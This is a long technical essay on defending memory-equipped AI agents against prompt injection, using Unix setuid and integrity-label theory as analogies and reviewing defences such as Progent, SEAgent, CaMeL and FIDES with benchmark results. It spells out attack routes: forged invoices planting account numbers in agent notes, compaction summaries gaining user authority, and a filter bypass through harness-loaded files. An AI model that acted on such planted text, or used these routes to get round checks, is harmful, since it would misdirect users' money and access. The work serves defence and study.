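*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, while a language model is "inherently confusable". In SQL injection, an attacker enters text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from all the text so far. David C therefore advises designers to limit the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid using a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

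This is a fair description of the model, but Hardy's solution did not require a compiler that was harder to confuse. It would have protected BILL because the customer had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. A payment tool could work the same way by accepting only unforgeable payee references that the user had issued. The agent might copy account X into its notes and try to pay it, but the tool would refuse because an account number is not one of those references.

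This is compatible with David C's practical advice, which recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. The strictest *Trojan Hippo* defence is one such safeguard. No attacks succeeded against it because the harness blocked the email whatever the model produced.

An agent that holds several valid references can still be misled into using the wrong one. Suppose the user has approved two suppliers, and an email from one of them results in a note that makes the agent pay it for the other's work. Both references are genuine, so the payment tool would accept either. At Tymshare, fixed code would have chosen between the compiler's two capabilities, but in an agent the model chooses after reading the note. Hardy's solution would limit the fraud to payees the user has approved, which is a considerable improvement, but it would not ensure that the right one gets the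 money.

David C also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent could not pay anyone while reading the invoice. But if it could still save the fraudster's account number in a note, and the harness restored its full privileges in the next session, it could pay the fraudster when the user asked it to pay the supplier.

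## What does setuid show about text that gains authority from where it is loaded?

Many Unix programs that drop their privileges and take them back get those privileges from the setuid bit, a setting on a program's file that makes the program run with the identity of the file's owner instead of the person who started it. Whatever the file contains then runs with the owner's authority. An agent's note has no such bit, but it can similarly gain authority from where the harness loads it.

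### How setuid works

Each Unix user has a number, called a user ID, and what a running program may do depends mainly on the user ID it runs with. User ID zero belongs to root, the administrator's account, which can access everything.

O'Reilly's *SUID and SGID* uses passwd, the program that changes a user's password, to explain why setuid is needed. Changing a password means editing a system file, but anyone who could edit that file directly could change everyone's password. Root therefore owns passwd, and the program has the setuid bit set. When a user starts passwd, it runs as root and can write to the password file, but its code changes only that user's entry.

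The program therefore needs to know both who started it and whose authority it has. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* describes three user IDs that Unix keeps for each running program. The real user ID identifies the owner of the running program, here Alice. The effective user ID determines what the program may do. The saved user ID is a copy of the effective ID from when the program started, kept so the program can switch back to it.

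| Moment | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice starts passwd | Alice | root | root |
| It drops privilege temporarily | Alice | Alice | root |
| It restores privilege | Alice | root | root |
| It drops privilege permanently | Alice | Alice | Alice |

Switching the effective ID is much like Hardy's "switch hats" call. It also limits the damage if an attacker takes over the program, but a temporary drop leaves root in the saved ID, so the attacker can switch back. Only a permanent drop removes root from the real, effective and saved IDs.

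Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on Dennis Ritchie's setuid bit in 1973. Almost thirty years later, Chen, Wagner and Dean (2002), in *Setuid Demystified*, found that programmers still could not reliably make a program drop its privileges. They compared Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD by writing software that tried each ID-changing call from each combination of IDs and recorded the result.

The setuid call was the most confusing. On FreeBSD, it changed all three IDs. On Linux and Solaris, it changed all three if the program's effective ID was root, but otherwise only the effective ID. It returned success either way, so a program could not tell from the result whether it had dropped its privileges permanently. Chen and colleagues also found mistakes in the FreeBSD and Red Hat manual pages, and a Linux bug that could leave a program with root's access to files after it had given up root in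 all three IDs.

The mail program sendmail had this problem twice. Version 8.10.1 started as root and was supposed to drop root permanently before doing anything risky for a user. A Linux bug let the user make the setuid call change only the effective ID, so root stayed in the saved ID. Version 8.12.0 ran with the privileges of a special mail group instead of root. But because it wasn't root, setgid, the equivalent call for groups, also changed only the effective ID, and the mail group's privileges stayed in the saved one. In both versions, an attacker who took over sendmail could regain privileges that its programmers thought were gone. Chen and colleagues recommend that programs check all three IDs after a permanent drop, then confirm that an attempt to regain the privilege fails.

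### Two ways to misuse a setuid program

Suppose Alice asks a program running as root to open a file. Root can open anything, so the program has to check whether Alice could have opened the file herself. Unix has a call for this named access, but Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, describe using it just before opening the file as a well-known mistake. The check and the opening are separate steps, and both refer to the file by name. If Alice can make the name refer to a different file in between, the program opens a file it never checked.

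Security engineers call this a check-to-use gap, and an agent's memory can have one too. A user might approve payments to a supplier on Monday, and the agent might look up the supplier's account in its notes on Friday. If someone has caused the account in the notes to change in the meantime, the approval covers an account the user never considered.

An attacker can also exploit a privileged program without precise timing, by influencing a file that the program will load later, such as a settings file or a helper program in a folder that the attacker can write to. The privileged program's own code is unchanged and may be correct, but the program now acts on the attacker's content with its owner's authority. A Unix manual page kept by TU Dortmund therefore tells programmers who write setuid programs to check the working directory, the environment settings and other things that the program inherits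 from whoever starts it. It also tells them to make sure that programs started at the user's request do not receive the setuid program's permissions.

The forged invoice works like the altered settings file, since its content only has to be somewhere the agent will read.

### A changed file loses its authority

The most direct attack on a setuid program would be to overwrite it. If Alice could replace the contents of passwd and the file kept its setuid bit, her own code would run as root. File permissions normally stop her from writing to the file, but Unix has a second safeguard. According to the Linux man page *chmod(2)*, Linux may turn off the setuid bit when a file is written, depending on the filesystem. This happens if the program doing the writing lacks a privilege called CAP_FSETID, which an ordinary user's programs do not have.

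Xinuos' *Maintaining system security*, a manual for the OpenServer version of Unix, explains why the system clears the setuid bit when a program is changed. An administrator can set the bit on a user's program without worrying that the user will swap in a different program under the same name. The manual gives the example of a user who removes debugging information from their own program. The edit is harmless, but the system removes the program's authority anyway, without checking whether the change is dangerous. The file's owner or a privileged administrator then has to turn the bit back on.

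Bruner (1990), in *clearing SUID and SGID bits on non-root write*, a post to an online discussion group, recalls hearing that Berkeley's programmers added the rule because of problems with a mail program. At first, a write by anyone cleared the bit, but this broke so many installation scripts that they made an exception for root. Bruner called the rule a hack and would have preferred to clear the bit only when someone other than the file's owner or a member of its group wrote to it. Karish (1991), in *Retaining file permissions*, quotes wording from the POSIX standard for Unix systems that a write "should" clear the bit, which made this a recommendation, not a requirement. The principle behind the rule is still a good one, because whoever turned the bit on was trusting particular contents, and that trust should lapse when the contents change.

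However, the rule protects only the program's own file. A settings file has no setuid bit to lose, so a change to it takes effect with the program's full authority.

Unix is stricter about scripts, which are text files that another program, called an interpreter, reads and carries out. According to Ubuntu's *execve* manual page, Linux and most other modern Unix systems ignore the setuid bit on scripts, so a script cannot use it to run with its owner's authority. One danger is another check-to-use gap, because the operating system gives the interpreter the script's name and the interpreter then opens the file itself. A script is probably the closest thing in Unix to a note that a language model reads and acts on.

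### What a note gains from its position

Coding agents load text files into positions that carry authority. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes CLAUDE.md files as instructions the user writes, but the agent can also edit a project's CLAUDE.md. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code puts the file's contents in a user message at the start of the next session. If the agent copied a sentence from a web page into the file, that sentence would then appear in a user message.

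OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads similar files called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins these files from the project's top folder down to the current one. Files nearer the current folder override the others because they come later in the prompt. The same sentence can therefore override a conflicting one or be overridden by it, depending on which folder its file is in.

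Either kind of file keeps its place after the agent edits it. Hu and colleagues observe that harnesses do not record who may act on a piece of memory, so the harness has no equivalent of the setuid bit to clear when the file is edited.

The setuid bit gives a program actual permissions, while a place in the context only gives text more influence over a model, which may still ignore the text. This difference is much smaller when other software uses that position to decide what the agent is permitted to do.

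### When a summary takes the user's place

In Progent, a defence against prompt injection, a model reads the user's request and writes a policy before the agent uses any tools. The policy lists the permitted tools and limits the values the agent may give them. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the policy. If the user asks only how much they spent in March, the policy should not permit a payment, whatever the agent reads in the bank records.

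Progent normally writes one policy for a whole session, which is a problem if the user later asks for something else. Fei and colleagues measured this with pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and email. The agent finished the second task in 7 of 60 sessions (12%) when the policy was fixed at the first request, and in 41 (68%) when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used a new policy for each request in the rest of their tests.

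Progent takes the user's request from the latest user message, but after compaction that message can be a summary inserted by the harness. Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In every case, the harness inserted the summary as a user message, and it became the latest one. They also reviewed the code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, and found that these insert the summary as a user message too.

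In one example, the user asks about March spending, and a bank record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request, and the new policy permits only one payment, to the attacker. Progent enforced its policy correctly both times, but the second policy came from text the user had not written.

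Fei and colleagues tested whether the summary's position was responsible by giving Progent different text after the same banking sessions. In each case, the user's next message only asked the agent to continue.

| What Progent read as the request | Policy gained new permissions | Policy permitted the attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| The user's next message alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
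| The summary, as a user message | 21 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| The user's next message, with the summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The summaries in the last row still contained the attacker's account number, but Progent did not treat them as part of the request. This is very close to setuid, where the same code can do different things depending on whether its file has the setuid bit.

In these tests, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the summaries. Newer models were much better at spotting planted instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, and the resulting policies rarely named the attacker. But the newer models seldom flagged an account number that looked like ordinary data.

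Fei and colleagues tested this with a rent payment. The user first states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, gives a different account number but doesn't tell the agent to do anything. The conversation is then compacted, again by GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, and the summaries put the two account numbers side by side. After that, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summaries permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), and policies that GPT-5.5 wrote from them did so in 59%. Policies that either model wrote from the user's own words never permitted the payment.

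An agent does not always send a payment that its policy permits. Fei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini continue 80 of these sessions with the summary's policy in force, and it paid the attacker in 33.

The results show that a defence can be sound on its own and still fail because of where a harness puts a summary. They do not measure how often users of Claude Code or Codex would lose money, because Progent is not part of either product and the researchers chose to write a new policy for each request. Some of the tests used summaries from real compactions. In five live Claude Code sessions, the notice contained only a field labelled "Rent account". Policies written afterwards from Claude Code's own summaries let the agent redirect the rent in four of the five sessions.

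### Keeping the user's words separate

Fei and colleagues found that when the model was told to leave account numbers out of its summaries, the attacker's payment was still permitted in 41% of banking cases, often because the policy no longer restricted who could receive the money. If the summary is moved out of the user's position, Progent receives only the latest message, such as "pay this month's rent", and not the earlier one in which the user gave the landlord's account. In the rent test, a policy based on the latest message alone left the recipient unrestricted every time.

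Their remedy is to give the agent and Progent different text. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent receives only what the user wrote, word for word. This takes three steps:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the harness attaches a cryptographic tag that only software holding a secret key can produce. It can also tag the output of tools that the developer has chosen to trust.
2. At compaction, the harness copies all the tagged messages unchanged and seals the complete list in its original order.
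3. Before Progent writes a policy, a program called the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If anything is wrong, the policy permits nothing.

The tags stop an attacker from inventing a user message. The seal on the order stops them from passing off an old message as new, and the count shows whether a message is missing, such as one in which the user cancelled a payment. Fei and colleagues prove that an attacker who cannot reach the keys and counters can make the gate block everything but cannot change the words Progent receives.

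On Unix, passwd runs as root, but its real user ID still identifies Alice. The gate similarly keeps a record of what the user asked for, regardless of how the summary describes the request.

Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked sessions under several arrangements:

| Text used for the policy | Text the agent read | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
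| Latest message only | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's words, through the gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's words, through the gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's words, through the gate | User's words only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The gate did not reduce useful work in these sessions, and checking the tags took less than half a millisecond per request. But moving the summary to a tool result worked nearly as well without any cryptography. The gate matters more in cases like the rent payment, where the policy depends on something the user said earlier. There it blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a working product.

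The gate alone would not stop the forged invoice. In the rent test, the user had stated the right account, but here the user says only "pay the supplier", so a policy based on the user's words has no account number to enforce. It must either refuse the payment or leave the recipient open, and several of the policies written through the gate did leave it open for this reason. Fei and colleagues prove that a convincing forgery cannot be told from a genuine record by its text alone, so if the user leaves the account number to a document, the system needs some way to verify who wrote it.

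### Who decides to promote a note?

The owner of a Unix program, or an administrator, has to turn the setuid bit on. They can inspect the code first, and that same code will run unless someone changes the file. A note often gains authority without a comparable decision. A developer chooses where summaries go, perhaps to keep the conversation running smoothly. A model later writes a summary, and the harness loads it without anyone deciding that a stranger's account number should count as the user's request.

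OpenAI has since made that decision explicitly for one part of Codex. Guardian, which reviews the agent's tool calls, has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user since October 15, 2026. Fei and colleagues tested Guardian by rewriting saved summaries to say that the user wanted a payment sent to the attacker. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new one approved none. They also built a similar filter, but it could still be bypassed by copying old user messages into a file that the agent can write to and that the harness later loads as user text, so the source label has to survive storage as well as compaction.

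A harness could borrow the Unix rule more directly. If the agent edited CLAUDE.md, the harness could stop loading it as a user message until the user approved the new version. This seems practical for a file that changes every few weeks. But an agent might update its ordinary notes many times a day, and a user who had to approve every change would probably stop reading the changes. The rule also works poorly for summaries, because a model writes a new one at each compaction, so a summary would never have the user's authority.

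The setuid bit gives root's authority to a program whose code limits how that authority is used. Passwd runs as root, but its code lets Alice change only her own password. A note loaded in the user's position has no code to limit it, so it can contain any request the user could make.

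## What does least privilege require of an agent with a memory?

Unlike passwd, a note has no code to limit it, so any limit has to come from the permissions of the agent that reads it. Least privilege is the usual principle for setting those permissions. It can greatly reduce the harm from a forged invoice, but an agent whose task depends on what it reads may need the permissions that least privilege would remove.

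### The principle and its companions

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under least privilege, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Three of their other principles matter for an agent with a memory:

- **Fail-safe defaults:** The system refuses access unless a rule permits it. People soon notice a mistaken refusal, but they may never notice a mistaken permission.
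- **Complete mediation:** The system checks every access to every object, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check.
- **Separation of privilege:** An important action needs two keys, held by different people or programs, so that deceiving one of them is not enough.

Least privilege mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. A permission check compares an action with a list of permitted actions, regardless of the reason for the action. A mail-sorting agent that cannot make payments will not pay a fraudster, whether it was deceived, misread an email or malfunctioned. This is useful with a language model because the harness often can't determine which of these has happened.

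Least privilege doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem, since a narrower license for the Tymshare compiler would still have left the statistics exposed. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review, which may find that the violation is harmless.

### Three places to stop the invoice

The harness can limit the agent's permissions when it writes the note about account X, when it reads the note back and when it makes the payment.

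An agent that sorts mail needs to read messages and move them between folders. It may also need to record that an invoice arrived, but it doesn't need to change where the supplier gets paid. The harness could let the agent add to an invoice log but block changes to payment details. This works only if the log and the payment details are stored separately. If the agent keeps everything in one free-text file, permission to record the invoice is also permission to write "pay this supplier at account X".

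Permissions can also shrink during a session. The harness could withdraw the payment tool for the rest of the session once it loads a note based on a stranger's email. The strictest defence Piet and colleagues tested blocked outgoing email in this way, and it stopped every attack but also much of the useful work. In the invoice case, the user has asked for a payment, so the agent would have to stop and ask for help.

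When the agent does pay, permission to use the payment tool is too broad, because the task needs only one payment to one supplier. The harness could accept only account numbers that the user has verified. It would then refuse account X by default, even without evidence of fraud. Complete mediation requires this check at the time of payment, since an earlier approval of the supplier doesn't cover a new account number. For a new account, separation of privilege could require a colleague to phone the supplier for confirmation. The colleague would have to get the phone number from somewhere other than the invoice, because otherwise the fraudster could answer the call and confirm the account.

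All of these limits apply equally to genuine and forged changes of bank, so somebody still has to handle the genuine ones.

### Permissions derived from the request

Writing limits by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent, the defence that Fei and colleagues tested, has a model write them. It blocks any call that no rule allows and lets the model propose changes to the policy as the agent works (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025).

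In their example, the user asks the agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email says to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the model allows posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox, which could lead the model to propose adding the tool for sending email.

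The useful addition and the harmful one both come from text in an email. Progent therefore treats them alike. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the agent's permissions. It treats any other update as an expansion, which needs approval. A program that solves logical formulas classifies each update, so a deceived model cannot disguise an expansion. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

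On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on useful work. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. In the main tests, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies, without the protection a careful approver would add. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

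*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen those policies. The approval step protects against this only if the approver can recognise a bad expansion of permissions.

The forged invoice could avoid the approval step. Suppose the user says "pay the supplier". If the first policy permits no payment until the agent has found the account number, permission to pay account X is an expansion, which somebody has to approve. But if the first policy permits a payment to any account, because the user didn't specify one, restricting it to account X is a narrowing. Progent would apply the narrowing without approval, just as it restricted the Slack posts to a name that the agent had looked up, and the fraudster would get the money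 even though the agent's permissions had never grown. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can produce overly broad policies, and they exclude attacks that stay within the task's least privilege.

### Escalation beyond what the task needs

A different definition does count the payment to account X as a violation. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from the user's request q and the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, T_q. An action includes its argument values. The agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ for which

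τ ∉ T_q.

The user may pay anyone, but paying account X is not part of paying the real supplier, so it is an escalation. However, only an oracle, an imaginary judge who knows exactly what each task requires, could supply T_q.

Their defence, SEAgent, uses general rules instead. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what each program may do. SEAgent keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, with an arrow wherever information passes between them. Labels on each tool record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trusted or private. One rule blocks a tool that makes moderately or highly sensitive changes if the graph contains a path to it from unvetted outside content. SEAgent applies this rule without checking whether that content caused the call.

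SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each request, but it stores the user's messages and the tool results along with their origins. A model can select stored entries for a later request but cannot rewrite them, and SEAgent restores their arrows to the graph. If the invoice were retrieved weeks later, it would still count as outside content, and the rule would block the payment. SEAgent preserves origins by not consolidating entries, so this protection does not cover notes the agent writes in its own words.

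No attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39% succeeded against an undefended agent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, another set of injection tests, where poisoned database entries had succeeded in up to 80% of cases in one category. Ji and colleagues measured useful work separately on API-Bank, a set of tool-calling tasks. They first ran the tests with each conversation combined into a single request, then ran the original conversations with SEAgent's memory turned on. The table gives the percentage of correct tool calls.

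| Tools needed | Single request, no defence | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, no defence | Conversation, SEAgent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Two | 79% | 71% | 74% | 50% |
| Three or more | 63% | 68% | 67% | 78% |

False alarms were rare, with two in the single-request tests. Ji and colleagues describe the overall loss with memory as modest (from 73% to 68%), but correct calls fell by about a third on tasks that needed two tools. Because the attacks and the useful work came from different benchmarks, the results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks the rules would block.

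SEAgent also departs from fail-safe defaults by allowing any action that no rule covers, so a missing rule or a wrong label can leave an unnoticed gap. Progent blocks such actions, which makes its mistakes easier to see but stops more legitimate work. When SEAgent prompts the user about a call, the user can choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here, since a pattern that was safe for one invoice may not be safe for the next.

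### Values the planner can pass on but not read

CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, both follow a design by Simon Willison that uses two models. A planning model sees the user's request and chooses tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A payment would work like this:

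1. The planning model asks for the supplier's note.
2. The harness stores the note in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to extract the account number, which the harness stores in a second variable.
4. The planning model proposes a payment to the account in the second variable.
5. The harness checks the proposal against its policy, fills in the account number and makes the payment.

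An instruction hidden in the note cannot make the planning model forward the inbox, because that model never reads the note. The variable resembles a capability because a program can pass it on without handling what it refers to. Unlike a capability, however, the variable does not give its holder permission to use what it refers to, and the harness may block its contents from entering a particular tool.

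In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a program from the user's request alone, and tool results cannot change it. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible and lets the planning model choose each step after the previous one. FIDES hides a value only if it is less trusted than what the model has already read. The model can ask to see a hidden value, but the harness then treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks calls with serious consequences.

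FIDES also offers a compromise, in which the planning model gets a limited answer about untrusted text without reading the text itself. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool. An outsider can still influence whether the agent creates an event, much as the attacker in Rajani and colleagues' example chose between 41 and 42, but cannot use a yes or no to give the planning model a new instruction.

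Costa and colleagues use this distinction to classify tasks. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the stored data is d, including the final answer. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

Otherwise, it is data-dependent. In their examples, a variable counts as the same argument whatever it contains. Forwarding three emails to a colleague is therefore data-independent, because the planning model can do it without reading them. Following the instructions in those emails is data-dependent, because different instructions need different tools.

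### What hiding costs in useful work

In the 2025 tests, FIDES with its policy checks on stopped every AgentDojo attack, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues excluded because the benchmark had misjudged them. With no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planning model could still read hidden text and act on it. The next table gives task success with GPT-4o and no attack. The basic agent with policy checks tracks which data is untrusted but doesn't hide any of it.

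| Area | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

Hiding values let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policy checks had blocked, except in travel, where the checks blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Some of the remaining failures were by design. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the agent can no longer schedule a payment. Other failures occurred because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better.

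Policy checks also cannot ensure that the model has a good reason for what it does. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden from the model, so it guessed from a large amount that a transaction was suspicious and changed the password. This completed the task and broke no rule.

Kolluri and colleagues, from the same research group, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES, because an undefended agent in a benchmark never has to ask permission, whereas many real products ask before any consequential action. So they counted how many tasks an agent could finish without asking a person. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24% of tasks without help. FIDES finished 50%, and Prudentia, a version that tells the planning model about the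 labels and rules, finished 59%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 37. These figures are based on the assumption that people approve the right actions.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

Few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 out of 97, though Costa and colleagues' broader category of data-dependent tasks covers about 20. Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark to test this harder case, and all 60 of its tasks require replanning along the way and involve at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may email the user a code and refuse a large transfer until the agent enters it. The user asked only for the transfer, but the agent now needs to read the inbox.

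CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Progent completed 2% to 28% of them, depending on the model. The table shows task success without an attack, then attack success.

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%; 38% | 7%; 2% | 0%; 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72%; 12% | 28%; 0.2% | 0%; 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72%; 0.9% | 17%; 0.2% | 0%; 0% |

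CaMeL failed because it fixes its plan before the agent sees the bank's reply. Progent can update its policy, but AgentDyn offers the agent about 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and Progent often misidentified the ones the agent needed. These errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

CaMeL may still be useful for tasks with a fixed plan, which Li and colleagues deliberately left out. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the tests didn't measure how much a person's help would have improved the results. Still, the loss of task success is hard to justify for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted attacks best of the three models without a defence. Progent reduced its task success by 55 percentage points to prevent attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time. That rate was for a standard attack, though, and attacks written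 for the specific scenarios succeeded 3% of the time. Neither test involved an instruction that had been in the agent's memory for weeks.

### When the request leaves something open

Deriving permissions from a request works only if the request contains enough information. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses AgentDyn's 60 tasks, classifies them by what the user left unspecified. It counts 18 as fully specified, 30 as leaving an argument value open, and 12 as leaving the action itself open. "Pay the supplier" would belong with the 30, because it specifies the action but not the account number. "Do what Alice's email says" would belong with the 12. A better policy-writing model could make fewer mistakes, but it could not derive an account number that the request doesn't include. Developers could write more of the rules themselves, but this takes a lot of work. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL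 out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks.

For the 30 tasks with an open value, a fixed plan may give false reassurance. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. CaMeL followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access.

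The forged invoice would work the same way. The planning model would never read the note, and the fraudster would not influence which tools it used. The fraudster needs to control only the account number, which reaches the payment tool inside a variable. Costa and colleagues assessed which AgentDojo tasks FIDES could ideally complete using policies that don't check argument values. Such policies would allow this payment.

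With FIDES, a developer can enforce a stricter policy that allows the text of an outgoing message to come from an untrusted source but requires its recipient to come from a trusted one. The equivalent rule for payments would let an outsider influence the reference line but not the account number. It would stop the payment to account X, as long as the harness still had a record that the number came from a stranger's invoice after the agent copied it into a note.

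## Why should derived data never outrank its least-trusted input?

The harness can track that account X came from a stranger only if the agent's note has its own integrity label, a mark that the system keeps outside the text to show how far the text may influence actions. Under the least-trusted-input rule, derived data gets the lowest label among its inputs, so the note would rank no higher than the invoice, however many of the user's own words the agent mixed into it. Computer scientists worked out this rule in the 1970s for programs and files. The operating systems that later used it had to make exceptions because the pure rule blocked too much ordinary work.

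### Biba's policies

In the mid-1970s, research on military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, dealt with who may change information. One of Biba's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Everyone should therefore be able to read the database, but almost no one should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot express both rules.

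Biba separated direct sabotage, in which an attacker overwrites data, from indirect sabotage, in which a program goes wrong because it used data or code that an attacker supplied. He compared the first to attacking someone with a knife and the second to poisoning their food. The forged invoice is indirect sabotage, because the agent itself writes account X into its notes.

Biba gave every program and file an integrity level and described several policies. He called programs "subjects" and files "objects".

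| Policy | When a program reads lower-level data | What a program may write to |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | the system refuses | files at its own level or lower |
| Low-water mark for subjects | the program drops to the level of the data | files at its current level or lower |
| Low-water mark for objects | the program drops to the level of the data | any file, but a higher file drops to the program's level |
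| Ring | nothing changes | files at its own level or lower |

Strict integrity and the low-water mark for subjects both prevent indirect sabotage. The low-water mark for objects lets the damage happen but makes it visible in the labels. The ring policy stops only direct sabotage and leaves each program to check what it reads. Biba also described an audit version, which records the lowest integrity level of any data that could have influenced each file but blocks nothing.

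According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that a program processes its inputs correctly. The low-water-mark policies assume only that a program adds no bad data of its own, though it may pick some up from what it reads. A language model doesn't clearly satisfy either assumption, since it might follow an instruction in an invoice or make up an account number. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the model itself as an input with the lowest authority.

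### How labels combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives a general account of what happens to labels when a program combines data. The model has a set of security classes, a relation that shows which classes may flow into which, and an operation that computes the class of a result from the classes of its inputs. Denning showed that under a few reasonable assumptions the classes form a lattice, which means that any two classes have a unique combination, even if neither ranks above the other. For example, a document that draws on both medical and financial records may go only to places allowed to hold both.

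Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy, but the same mathematics works for integrity. Let a higher label mean more authority. If a program derives y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

label(y) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ)).

Some papers order labels the other way. Kolluri and colleagues place trusted data below untrusted data and combine labels with a "join", which picks the higher one. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data therefore still counts as untrusted.

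Suppose an agent's harness uses four levels: external (0), tool (1), user (2) and operator (3). The agent builds its knowledge of the supplier in three steps.

| What the agent writes | Inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier profile | user's description (2), purchase history from the accounting tool (1) | min(2, 1) = 1, tool |
| Updated profile | supplier profile (1), invoice from outside (0) | min(1, 0) = 0, external |
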